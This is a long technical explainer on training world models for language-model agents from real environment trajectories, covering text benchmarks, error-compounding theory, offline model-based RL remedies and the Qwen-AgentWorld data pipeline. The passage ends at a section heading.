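# Training world models for language-model agents on real environment trajectories

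## What a world model for a language-model agent is

A world model predicts how an environment will respond to an action. The idea comes from control engineering and reinforcement learning, where the environment might be a robot's surroundings or a video game, and the prediction might be an image or a list of numbers. In the past few years, researchers have applied it to agents built on large language models, which are programs that read text, decide what to do, and act by writing text, such as a shell command or a call to a company's database. The environment also responds in text, so a language model can be trained or prompted to write the response in the environment's place.

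A world model can rely on general knowledge of how shells and web pages behave, or developers can train it on logs of what a real environment returned. Logs take effort to collect and cover only the situations that somebody recorded. Training on them may also improve the model's predictions without improving the agent's decisions.

Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that people apply the term "world model" to video generators, learned simulators and models that output future observations and actions together. Work on language-model agents mostly uses the term more narrowly, for a model that takes the history and a proposed action and predicts the text the environment returns.

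### The agent loop

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turns household chores from a 3D simulator into text games, which have since become a common test bed for this work. Each game puts the agent in a room, lists the furniture and sets a task, such as cooling a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. In an example from *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), the agent types the command "go to sidetable 1", and the game replies that the agent has arrived and that the table holds a mug, a pepper shaker and a tomato. That reply is the observation. The agent reads it and types another command, repeating this until it finishes the task or runs out of steps.

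*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a full episode in which an agent has to put a pillow on an armchair. The agent goes to the bed and finds a book, a laptop and two pillows. It types "pick up pillow 1" and gets back "Nothing happens." It asks for help, learns that the game requires the verb "take", and finishes on its seventh action. As in this episode, much of what a predictor has to learn concerns the rules of an interface more than the behaviour of objects.

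The history is everything the agent has observed and done so far. A transition is one history, one action and the observation that followed. A trajectory is the sequence of actions and observations in one episode. The policy is the model that chooses the actions. Many authors call the observation the "next state", which is convenient but slightly wrong, as explained below.

In Zhu's notation the history at step $t$ is $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, where $o$ stands for observations and $a$ for actions. With $g$ for the task, the policy is a probability distribution over actions, $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)$. The world model is a distribution over observations:

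$$p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. A language model computes this distribution one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, multiplying together the probability of each token given everything before it. The policy and the world model are therefore both distributions over text given other text, so one network can serve as both. Li and colleagues also make their predictor output a 0 or 1 for whether the task has succeeded. A simulator needs a signal like this to score an episode.

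### What the text leaves out

ALFWorld's program keeps a list of facts about the room. In one state described in the paper, the agent is standing at a closed microwave with a mug inside. The agent sees only a sentence saying that the microwave is closed. When the agent opens the door, the program looks up the contents and inserts them into a text template.

So the best possible predictor, if it has only the history to go on, must average over every hidden state that fits that history:

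$$p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = \sum_{s,\,s'} p(o_{t+1} \mid s')\; p(s' \mid s, a_t)\; p(s \mid h_t)$$

In this formula, $s$ is the true state before the action and $s'$ is the true state after it. From right to left, the factors describe how likely each hidden state is given what the agent has seen, how the action changes that state, and what text the new state produces. In ALFWorld the middle factor is nearly trivial because actions have predictable effects, such as opening a closed drawer, so the uncertainty is in $p(s \mid h_t)$. If a game put a pencil in the drawer half the time and nothing the other half, even a perfect predictor would be wrong on half of all first openings. After the first opening, the contents are part of the history, so an error about them is avoidable.

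Li and colleagues get around this by telling the predictor what is hidden. Their ALFWorld prompt opens with a block that the agent never sees, which lists, for instance, a dish sponge and a pencil inside the closed drawer 2. They do the same for ScienceWorld, another text game, but not for the environments where no complete description is available. This greatly affects what the accuracy figures mean, because a predictor given the hidden contents only has to keep track of how they change.

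The predictor in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* works without the list. In one of its printed outputs, the agent needs a knife and is considering going to the countertop. The model reasons that countertops usually hold kitchen items and predicts a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork. The real countertop held two butter knives, sponges, forks, a mug and a spatula, among other things. The prediction is a sensible guess about kitchens, but it is wrong about the one item the task depended on, because ALFWorld treats a butter knife and a knife as different objects.

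### Why anyone wants predictions

Real interaction can be slow, expensive or impossible to undo, as when an agent cancels the wrong flight. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also lists safety risks and data privacy as problems, and notes that a real environment often cannot be reset after a failure. Training on benchmarks can also be slow and expensive. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* reports that training a policy on the customer-service benchmark $\tau^2$-Bench took an average of five days on eight high-end GPUs, and describes replacing the benchmark's official simulated customer, played by GPT-4.1, with an open model to save money.

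*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026), Alibaba's report on a world model covering seven kinds of environment, explicitly sets cost reduction aside as a reason for building one. It argues for simulation because outsiders cannot run some real systems, some operations are irreversible, and a simulator lets developers control the conditions an agent faces. For example, the team can instruct the simulator to behave as a machine with 2 GB of free disk space, on which a large software package downloads normally and then fails while unpacking. Real machines seldom produce such a failure when it is needed. However, there may be no real log of that failure to check the simulated one against.

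ALFWorld's text version was an early example of a fast substitute for a slower environment, though people wrote its rules by hand. It ran about 6 training episodes per second, against 0.9 for the 3D version. Agents trained in text solved 34% of tasks in unfamiliar 3D rooms, against 23% for agents trained in 3D from the start. Both were given perfect object detection and navigation. Shridhar and colleagues suggested that future work learn "textual dynamics models" from interaction instead of writing rules by hand for each new domain, which is close to what the field does now.

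The idea is much older than language models. In Dyna, which Richard Sutton proposed around 1990, an agent learns from each real step, also uses it to update a model of the environment, and then takes extra practice steps inside the model. In "World Models" (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to predict compressed video game frames, trained a small controller inside those predictions, and then transferred it to the actual game. The Dreamer systems of Danijar Hafner and colleagues, from 2019 on, learned behaviour from long sequences of compact internal states predicted by a model.

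All of these predictors learned from recorded experience in the environment they were meant to predict, so researchers rarely discussed grounding. In "Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model" (2023), Shibo Hao and colleagues instead prompted an ordinary language model, with no training on the environment, to predict the situation after each candidate step, then searched over the predictions for a good plan. This made it possible to measure how much real logs add.

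### A separate model, or a skill in the agent's own weights

Hao and colleagues used predictions to plan before committing to each action. Dyna and its successors used them as training experience for the agent. In both cases, predicting is distinct from choosing actions. For language-model agents, the predictor is often a separate network, which the Qwen Team calls "decoupling". The alternative, which they call "unifying", is to train the agent's own weights first to predict observations and then to act. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* does this with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

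A high accuracy score means different things depending on whether the world model is used as a simulator, as a planning aid, or as a skill trained into the agent's weights. A simulator feeds its own predictions back in as history, so an early mistake can make all the later predictions wrong. A planning aid can get many details wrong as long as it ranks the candidate actions correctly. When prediction is a skill trained into the weights, nobody needs to read the predictions after training, and the test is whether learning to make them left the agent better at choosing actions.

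Supervised fine-tuning is one of two training methods that appear throughout. It gives the model an input and a target text and adjusts the weights to make that text more probable, token by token. For a world model, the input is the history and the action, and the target is the recorded observation. Because the method scores every token against the target, it penalises a harmless rewording as well as a wrong object.

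Reinforcement learning needs no target text. The model writes several answers to the same input, a rule scores each one, and the update makes the above-average answers more likely. For a policy, the score is typically whether the task succeeded. For a predictor, it can be how closely the prediction matches what happened. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* converts the predicted and actual observations into vectors that represent their meaning and, for ALFWorld, gives a score of 1 if the vectors are close enough and 0 otherwise.

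### How real a "real trajectory" is

A predictor is grounded when it is trained or tested on observations that a real environment returned, and it can be more or less grounded. The term "real environment" rarely refers to the physical world.

In the most strictly defined environments, an ordinary program writes the observation. ALFWorld does this for household chores and ScienceWorld for school science. One ScienceWorld task is to measure the melting point of tin, then pick a blue box if it is above 200 degrees Celsius or an orange one if it is below. WebShop is a mock online store where the agent searches and clicks to find a product that fits an instruction. The program's replies are exact for its own world, but they may not hold elsewhere. For example, ALFWorld's text engine lets an agent put a large pot in a microwave, which the 3D simulator it imitates may not allow.

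In other benchmarks, a language model is part of the environment. *$\tau^2$-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests customer-service agents in retail, airline and telecom settings, where the agent either calls a tool or writes to the customer. Code running on a database answers the tool calls. A language model with a scripted problem plays the customer, and in the telecom setting it can also operate a mock phone, for instance by switching off airplane mode. *$\tau^2$-Bench* reports that this simulated customer's error rate is 16% in telecom and 40% in retail. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* collected transitions from this benchmark, using two different models to play the customer, and about 40% of those transitions are customer replies. It treats all of these transitions as real environment output, which in a sense they are. But a predictor trained on the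 customer replies is learning to imitate another language model, and its accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would predict human customers.

*StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) is a less clear case, because its stored responses mix real API outputs with a language model's imitations. It tests agents on thousands of public web APIs, many of which had stopped working. When Guo, Cheng and colleagues tried the APIs of its predecessor, only 44.4% of calls succeeded. Their server first looks for a stored response. If there is none, it calls the live API, and if that call fails, GPT-4 Turbo imitates the API from its documentation and up to five stored calls. The server then saves the answer, whether it came from the API or from GPT-4 Turbo.

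In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues trained on 160,000 public StableToolBench samples. They print one response under the heading "Real Trajectory", which they also use for an ALFWorld episode. The response, a list of Japanese banks with their transfer codes, looks genuine, but in practice "real trajectory" means whatever the benchmark returned, whether a program or a language model wrote it.

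Predicted responses are further removed from the real environment. A model fine-tuned on records is grounded through its training data, though that data can include synthetic examples. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 95,000 pairs of API requests and responses, some of which GPT-4o had written to fill gaps. The least grounded option is a model with no such training, prompted to imitate the environment from general knowledge. The paper compares its fine-tuned model with GPT-4o prompted in this way, using BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of word overlap with the true response. On APIs with a middling number of training examples, the fine-tuned model scored 80 and GPT-4o scored 12. On successful calls to APIs absent from the training data, the fine-tuned model had a much smaller advantage, scoring 36 to GPT-4o's 13.

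## What theory says about prediction errors and missing data

MirrorAPI, the simulator fine-tuned on records of API calls, was much less accurate on APIs missing from those records. Reinforcement learning theory, much of it older than language-model agents, provides ways to estimate how much such errors and gaps reduce an agent's performance. Most of it assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment. A language-model agent's history can serve as the state, since it contains everything the agent has seen. But then almost every state is new, because two episodes rarely share the same history for long.

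### How small errors add up

The basic result is the simulation lemma, from Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh's 2002 paper on exploration. It bounds how much a policy's performance can differ between a real environment and an imperfect model of it. The version below follows Lobel and Parr's *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024), but simplifies it by assuming that the model predicts all rewards correctly.

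Under the policy, the real environment moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s)$, which the model estimates as $\hat P(s' \mid s)$. Each step gives a reward $R(s)$ between 0 and 1. A discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. $V(s)$ is the policy's expected total discounted reward from $s$ in the real environment, and $\hat V(s)$ is the same total in the model. Neither can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, called the effective horizon, which is 100 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$. The error $\varepsilon$ is the largest total probability that the model puts on wrong next states from any one state. If a drawer is always empty and the model gives "empty" a probability of 97%, the error there is 0.03.

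The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

$$V(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, V(s'), \qquad \hat V(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s)\, \hat V(s')$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first, then adding and subtracting $\gamma \sum \hat P\, V$, gives

$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[P(s' \mid s) - \hat P(s' \mid s)\big] V(s') + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s)\big[V(s') - \hat V(s')\big]$$

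The first sum is the cost of one wrong prediction. The model moves at most $\varepsilon$ of the probability to the wrong place, and no two states differ in value by more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, so this sum is at most $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The second sum is the gap that carries over from the next state. If $\Delta$ is the largest gap at any state, the second sum is at most $\gamma\Delta$. So $\Delta \le \gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma) + \gamma\Delta$, and solving for $\Delta$ gives the lemma:

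$$|V(s) - \hat V(s)| \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The horizon is squared because the model can make an error at every step, and each error can spoil all the reward still to come. For a task of exactly $H$ steps without discounting, the bound is $\varepsilon H(H-1)/2$. With 30 steps and a 1% error, that is 4.35 out of a possible 30. Errors in predicted rewards matter less because each one affects only its own step.

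For 300 steps, the same formula gives an error bound of 448.5, which is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 300. Lobel and Parr attribute this to the recursion, which allows the model to misplace the same probability repeatedly. They track how much the real and simulated distributions overlap, and show that the overlap after $t$ steps is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. Their bound for the 300-step case is about 205. They also show that, with discounting, no smaller bound can hold in general. Their example is a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, in a model that wrongly moves a little probability to a dead end each time. A policy that is optimal in the model falls short of the best policy in the real environment by at most twice the value error.

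Most language-agent tasks give a single reward for success at the end. The value therefore never exceeds 1, which removes one of the two horizon factors from the error bound. The success rate in the simulator can differ from the real one by at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^H$.

### The arithmetic of a 30-step task

The same expression gives a rule of thumb. Suppose a task takes 30 steps, any wrong prediction ruins the simulated episode, and errors are independent. A predictor with 99% accuracy per step then leaves $0.99^{30}$, or 74%, of episodes intact. At 95% accuracy, 21% remain intact. Keeping 90% of episodes intact takes about 99.65% accuracy per step.

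In practice, errors at different steps are not independent, which can make error-free episodes either more or less common than independence would predict. Errors cluster, which leaves more episodes without any. If a model has a 1% error rate because it gets six steps wrong in one episode out of twenty and none wrong in the rest, 95% of episodes are error-free. But the 99% accuracy figure usually comes from tests that give the model a real history. In a simulated rollout, one wrong prediction leaves the model continuing from text unlike its training data, so the next error becomes more likely. Zhu describes the same problem for policies that copy demonstrations, whose own mistakes take them into situations the demonstrations barely cover. Researchers have measured this drift in simulated episodes by replaying them in the real environment.

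The assumption that every prediction error makes an episode fail is also too strict. For example, predicting one extra mug in a kitchen rarely changes how the episode ends.

### Why a good score on the log can mislead

The lemma needs $\varepsilon$ to hold at every state and for every action. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that developers can hardly achieve or check such a worst-case figure. What they can measure is average error on held-out records. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gives a version of the lemma that works with averages:

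$$|J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi)| \le \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}} \big\| \hat P(\cdot \mid s,a) - P(\cdot \mid s,a) \big\|_1$$

$J(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns in the real environment, $\hat J(\pi)$ is what it earns in the model, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, which is twice the misplaced probability. The important symbol is $d^\pi$, how often $\pi$ itself visits each state and takes each action there in the real environment.

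The relevant error is the model's average error under the new policy $\pi$, but the logged error is an average over an earlier policy's behaviour. The logged error limits the error under $\pi$ only if the log covers what $\pi$ does. If $\pi$ takes no action more than $C$ times as often as the log does, the model's error under $\pi$ is at most $C$ times the logged error. Suppose the log contains a certain action once in 1,000 steps and $\pi$ takes it constantly. Then $C$ is 1,000, and a model with an average error of 0.1% on the log could always be wrong about that action. If the log never contains the action, $C$ is infinite and the logged error puts no limit on the model's error under $\pi$.

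Language models have one advantage here, because supervised fine-tuning is the maximum-likelihood training that the theory calls for. It makes the recorded outcomes as probable as possible, token by token. Older systems often predicted a single next image and minimised its pixel distance from the real one. Jiang suggests that this mismatch with the theory, more than accumulated error, gave learned models a reputation for failing over long rollouts.

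Planning makes the coverage problem worse. A planner picks the action with the highest predicted reward, so its choice is more likely than the average candidate to be one whose reward the model overestimates. These errors persist where there are no records to correct them. Reinforcement learning inside a simulator has the same bias, since it reinforces whatever the simulator rewards. Researchers call this model exploitation.

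Suppose an agent can finish a task by either of two routes, and the log contains many attempts at Route A but none at Route B.

| | Attempts in the log | Model's predicted success | Prediction minus a 0.3 penalty for unlogged actions | True success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | many | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Route B | none | 95% | 65% | 40% |

The planner picks Route B because its predicted success rate is 95%, against 90% for Route A. But Route B succeeds only 40% of the time, 50 points below Route A. A test on held-out records would not have revealed this error, because those records all concern Route A, which the model predicts perfectly. With the penalty, Route B's score falls to 65, so the planner picks Route A.

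The penalty makes the planner pick Route A even if Route B really succeeds 99% of the time, which gives up 9 percentage points. If B's true rate is believed to be either 40% or 99%, the penalty is worth using when the chance of 40% is above roughly 15%, because the possible loss of 50 points then outweighs the possible gain of 9. Choosing between faithfulness and coverage often involves this kind of comparison, and the log alone isn't enough to estimate the probability it depends on.

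### Three remedies

*Short rollouts from real states.* Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, introduced model-based policy optimisation, or MBPO. The method trains a model on real data, picks a random state from that data, and lets the current policy act inside the model for only $k$ steps from there. It trains the policy on many such fragments, collects more real data, and repeats. A task can then last 1,000 steps while no simulated stretch lasts more than a few. Sutton's Dyna is the case $k=1$. Their bound shows the trade-off:

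$$\eta(\pi) \ge \eta^{\text{branch}}(\pi) - 2 r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^{k+1}\varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{\gamma^k \varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + \frac{k\,\varepsilon_m}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

Here $\eta(\pi)$ is the real return, $\eta^{\text{branch}}(\pi)$ is the return under the branching scheme, and $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step. $\varepsilon_\pi$ is how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and $\varepsilon_m$ is the model's error under the current policy. The first two terms shrink as $k$ grows because longer fragments reflect more of what the new policy does. The last term grows with $k$ because model errors accumulate. The first two terms add up to $\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)^2$, so one more simulated step tightens the bound as long as $\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi > \varepsilon_m$. At $k = 0$ this condition is $\varepsilon_\pi > \varepsilon_m$,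 so by this bound the model is worth using only if its error is smaller than the change in the policy.

An earlier bound in the same paper relied on a worst-case assumption about the model's error on the new policy's states. Taken literally, it favoured $k=0$, which means never using the model. Janner and colleagues then measured the model's error and found that it rose more slowly with policy change when the model had more data. They use this result to justify a nonzero $k$.

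*A penalty for uncertainty.* MBPO keeps collecting real data, which corrects the model wherever the policy goes. With only a fixed log there is no such correction. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from every predicted reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

The function $u(s,a)$ is meant to be an upper bound on the model's error for that state and action, and $\lambda$ converts it into units of reward. If the bound holds and $\lambda$ is large enough, the penalised return in the model never exceeds the true return, so improving the penalised return raises a lower bound on real performance. In the two-route example, the model's error about B is 0.55, the difference between the predicted 95% and the true 40%. A valid penalty would be at least that large and would put B at 40% or less. The penalty of 0.3 is too small to be valid because it leaves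 B at 65%, but it is large enough to change the decision.

Nobody can compute a guaranteed $u$ for a neural network. As *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes, MOPO instead trains several copies of the model, uses the largest spread that any of them predicts as $u$, and tunes $\lambda$. The theoretical guarantee does not cover this substitute.

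*A halt at the edge of the known.* Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, divide states and actions into known and unknown. A pair is known if the method can guarantee that the model's error there is at most some $\alpha$. Any unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, where the agent stays forever and receives $-\kappa$ at every step:

$$\hat P_p(s' \mid s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ for } s' = \text{HALT} & \text{if } (s,a) \text{ is unknown or } s = \text{HALT} \\ \hat P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

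In practice, the detector flags a pair when the predictions of two copies of the model differ by more than a threshold, according to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The method matched or beat all competing algorithms in 12 of 20 benchmark settings, compared with 5 for the best earlier algorithm.

MOReL's guarantee depends on how well the log covers the best possible policy's actions. With enough data, most terms in the bound on the gap between the learned policy and the best one go to zero. The remaining term is proportional to $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{T}]$, where $T$ is the step at which the best policy first needs an unknown action. This term is small if that happens late. If it happens on the first step, the guarantee gives no useful bound, and Kidambi and colleagues prove that no method working from a fixed log can do much better in the worst case. Yu and colleagues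 justify their softer penalty by arguing that a policy can take a few risky steps and return to familiar states, which HALT rules out.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) disputes the need for either kind of pessimism when learning from a fixed log, and argues for long rollouts with no explicit penalty.

### Which remedies have reached language world models

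Of these methods, short rollouts have spread the furthest. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) adapts MBPO to robot policies that take in images and instructions, and starts rollouts first from states near the end of a task, then from earlier ones. Its model predicts compressed internal representations rather than text. *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) is closer to the setting of language-model agents. It fine-tunes a language model to predict next states and lets the agent vary how many steps it looks ahead before acting. It also trains the predictor on the agent's own attempts as well as expert demonstrations, so the data includes actions an expert would not take.

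Branching should suit text, because a developer can start a fragment mid-episode just by pasting in a recorded history, without restoring a real system to that state. Scoring the fragments is harder, because they normally end before the task does. MBPO handles this with a learned estimate of future reward, but language-agent training often has only a success score for the whole episode.

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) addresses exploitation directly in automated AI research. A language model predicts how proposed experiments will turn out, using records of past experiments in its prompt. The method then runs a few of the proposals with the highest predicted scores and adds the real outcomes to the records. In the two-route example, this would mean trying Route B a few times, which would soon correct the overestimate. The paper contrasts this with another system,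 WMRL, which rescales predicted rewards with a curve fitted to real results at every training step. Because the curve only rises, it can correct the size of predictions but not their order, so a model that ranks Route B above Route A would still do so after rescaling.

The penalty and the halt do not seem to have an established counterpart for text. Training several copies of a large model takes a lot of compute, and uncertainty about text is hard to measure. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the penalty should measure only uncertainty that comes from missing data, not randomness in the environment. In ALFWorld, for example, penalizing the unavoidable uncertainty about what a closed drawer holds would discourage the agent from opening drawers, which is often how it solves the task.

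### When the most accurate predictor is the wrong one to use

All of these remedies aim to reduce or avoid prediction error. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) question that aim in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. A model is trained to make the recorded next states as probable as possible, with every record weighted equally, but it is used to choose actions that earn the highest reward. A perfect model would meet both goals, but real models are imperfect and can be accurate about things that matter little for reward while getting important ones wrong. An overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives the example of a model that learns to predict the background of a video because it fills most of the pixels, and neglects the small moving object that the agent has to control.

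In the two-route example, the model's predictions are off by 55 points in total, and it picks the wrong route. A model that predicted 50% for A and 0% for B would be off by 80 points but would pick the right one.

Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of a simple task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright, and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. Higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward on data from expert runs, but there was no clear trend on data spread over the whole range of states. They then took one cart-and-pole model that earned a reward of 176 and adjusted its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to make the controller fail without hurting the predictions. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood of the recorded data rose slightly.

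The adjusted model came from a deliberate search, so the experiment shows that such models exist but not how often ordinary training produces them. The tasks are also tiny compared with a shell or a web store. The concern still applies to these larger environments. In a 200-token observation, the next action may depend on a single token, as with the knife and the butter knife in ALFWorld, and supervised fine-tuning gives that token no extra weight. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to records near the best trajectory, which helped when data was scarce but requires knowing that trajectory beforehand.

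One reply is to change what counts as a good model. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calls a model value equivalent to the environment if it gives the same answers in the calculations a planner performs. For every policy $\pi$ in a chosen set, every value function $v$ in a chosen set, and every state $s$:

$$\tilde r_\pi(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde P_\pi(s' \mid s)\, v(s') = r_\pi(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s' \mid s)\, v(s')$$

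Symbols with a tilde refer to the model. The predicted next states can be wrong in any way that leaves these sums unchanged, so the model doesn't have to capture details that don't affect the task. Grimm argues that this explains why MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, succeeded by learning to predict rewards and values without having to reproduce the board.

Jiang shows that training on rewards alone can also favor a false model. Suppose an environment moves at random to state A, where "left" gives a reward of 1 and "right" gives 0, or to state C, where the rewards are reversed. A false model predicts that the next state is always B, where either action gives 0.5. MuZero-style training rolls the model forward from its own predicted states and compares predicted rewards with recorded ones. The true model picks A or C at random and is wrong half the time, for an average squared error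 of 1/2. The false model is always off by 0.5, for an average squared error of 1/4. Training therefore favors the false model, which gives the best policy a value of 0.5 when its true value is 1.

Value equivalence also depends on the chosen policies and value functions, so a model that drops everything irrelevant to one set of tasks may be useless for another. This is one reason to keep predicting the full observation when an agent has to handle many different requests.

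### Whether a capable agent must have a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment behaves, whether or not anyone trained it to predict.

The premises are strict. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its rules never change, the agent sees the full state, and it is possible to get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal and picks actions without randomness. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, with $n$ above 1, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. Then an outsider can reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

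$$\big|\hat P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(1-P(s' \mid s,a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

In the proof, an outsider estimates how often action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$ by giving the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways: try $a$ in $s$ many times and land in $s'$ at most $k$ times, or make the same number of tries and land there more than $k$ times. The two alternatives start with different first actions, so the agent's first action shows which one it treats as more likely to succeed. The outsider repeats this for different values of $k$ to find where the agent switches. If it switches near 30 out of 100 tries, the probability is about 0.3.

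For a transition with probability 0.5, goals of depth 101 and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.07. An agent with $\delta = 0.9$, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent, has about the same error bound at depth 1,001. But for a transition with probability 0.001, the first agent's error can be nearly five times the probability, so the agent may have learned nothing about a failure that occurs once in a thousand tries. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action need not contain a world model.

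They tested the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the premise, but the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with low average error.

Language-model agents also break the theorem's premises because they see only what the environment prints, and some of their actions, such as cancelling a flight, may be irreversible. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize their choices and see only part of the state, provided $\delta$ is below one half. The extension still defines goals in terms of the hidden state. Cifuentes notes that if the goals concern only what the agent observes, even a perfect agent need not know the underlying environment.

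The theorem also doesn't establish how best to train an agent. It covers any sufficiently capable agent, however it was trained, so an agent that reached that level through success rewards alone would also have learned a world model. Richens and colleagues take the theorem as a reason to build explicit world models, since a capable agent must learn one anyway. But the proof doesn't show that training an agent to predict makes it capable faster, or that recorded transitions work better than invented ones. It also doesn't show that an agent uses its model when it acts. Researchers can test this by training agents on wrong next states and checking whether their decisions get worse.

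## How recorded interactions become training data for a predictor

The bounds in the previous section assume a fixed set of recorded transitions and training that maximizes the probability of every recorded outcome. In practice, developers decide which transitions to keep, what the model reads before it predicts, which words count towards the loss and what earns a reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* is a useful case study because it explains these decisions in order and reports several that failed.

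The Qwen Team trained two models, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, to imitate seven kinds of environment: terminals, software repositories, web search, tool servers, web browsers, Android phones and desktop computers. For browsers, phones and desktops, the models read and write a text description of the screen instead of an image, similar to what a screen reader uses.

### Where the trajectories come from

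The team collected more than 10 million trajectories, mainly from machines it runs itself, such as isolated containers for running code, tool servers, terminals, and virtual phones and desktops. Software generates tasks, and AI agents attempt them continuously. The team also gathers public records, such as recorded terminal sessions and logs of tool calls. Because these records are messy, a chain of AI agents cleans, divides and scores them, and only sequences that pass every stage go into training. The public records add unusual shell workflows and rare errors that the team's own tasks tend to miss. The team also reuses trajectories from the development of its earlier models, after removing the agents' reasoning and keeping only actions and observations.

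Pre-training uses data from the team's machines and the public records. The two later stages use only the reused trajectories, and far fewer of them, with 7,094 for fine-tuning and 92,308 for reinforcement learning. Trajectories in the reinforcement learning set average 13 turns and about 19,000 tokens.

In most of this data, an AI agent chose the actions and the system it was acting on produced the responses, so the responses are real but cover only the kinds of actions those agents tended to take.

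### From a trajectory to a training example

A trajectory with 13 turns can supply 13 training examples. In the example for turn 5, the input is everything up to and including the fifth action, and the target is the observation that followed it. The trajectory already records the observation for every turn, so nobody has to label the examples.

The pipeline first discards trajectories with fewer than two turns, those that call tools missing from the declared list, and screen-based ones spoiled by a CAPTCHA, an HTTP error or a missing file. It then removes two kinds of turn. The first is the failed attempts in a retry cycle, where an agent sends a garbled command, gets an error and tries again. Simply deleting these turns would break the chain of states, so the pipeline carries the current state forward to the next valid turn. The second kind occurs in screen-based environments, when the screen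 looks the same before and after the action, usually because the system was slow. A model trained on many such turns learns to copy the previous screen whatever the agent does.

These filters help the predictor learn what actions do, but they also make the data less like the real environment, where web pages show CAPTCHAs and buttons sometimes don't respond. A model trained on few failed clicks will probably overestimate how often clicks work, and a test on data filtered the same way would not reveal this.

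### What the model reads before it predicts

Each example starts with a prompt that describes the model's job, lists the possible actions and gives a few sample turns. Many prompts also describe the environment's initial state, which for a terminal can include the operating system, installed packages, free disk space and working directory.

The initial state serves the same purpose as the hidden block that Li and colleagues gave their ALFWorld predictor, though it is only a summary. For example, the sample terminal prompt lists Python 3.10.12 and gcc 11.4.0 but not the contents of every file on disk. If the agent opens a file whose contents are not in the prompt or the history, the model has to guess them.

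In the search environment, the prompt also contains the question the agent is trying to answer, the correct answer, and an instruction not to reveal that answer. The team reconstructed these instructions from the finished trajectories. For some terminal data, the team also added instructions that specify how the output should look, so that the model learns to follow such instructions later.

Another AI agent wrote the prompt templates. In each round, the agent revised a template, the world model used that template to predict real held-out observations, and a judge model scored the predictions. Twelve parallel runs of ten rounds produced templates of about 30 to 1,100 lines, and human reviewers approved the final versions. Fine-tuning uses ten of them at random so that the model doesn't depend on one wording.

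### Pre-training, and which words count

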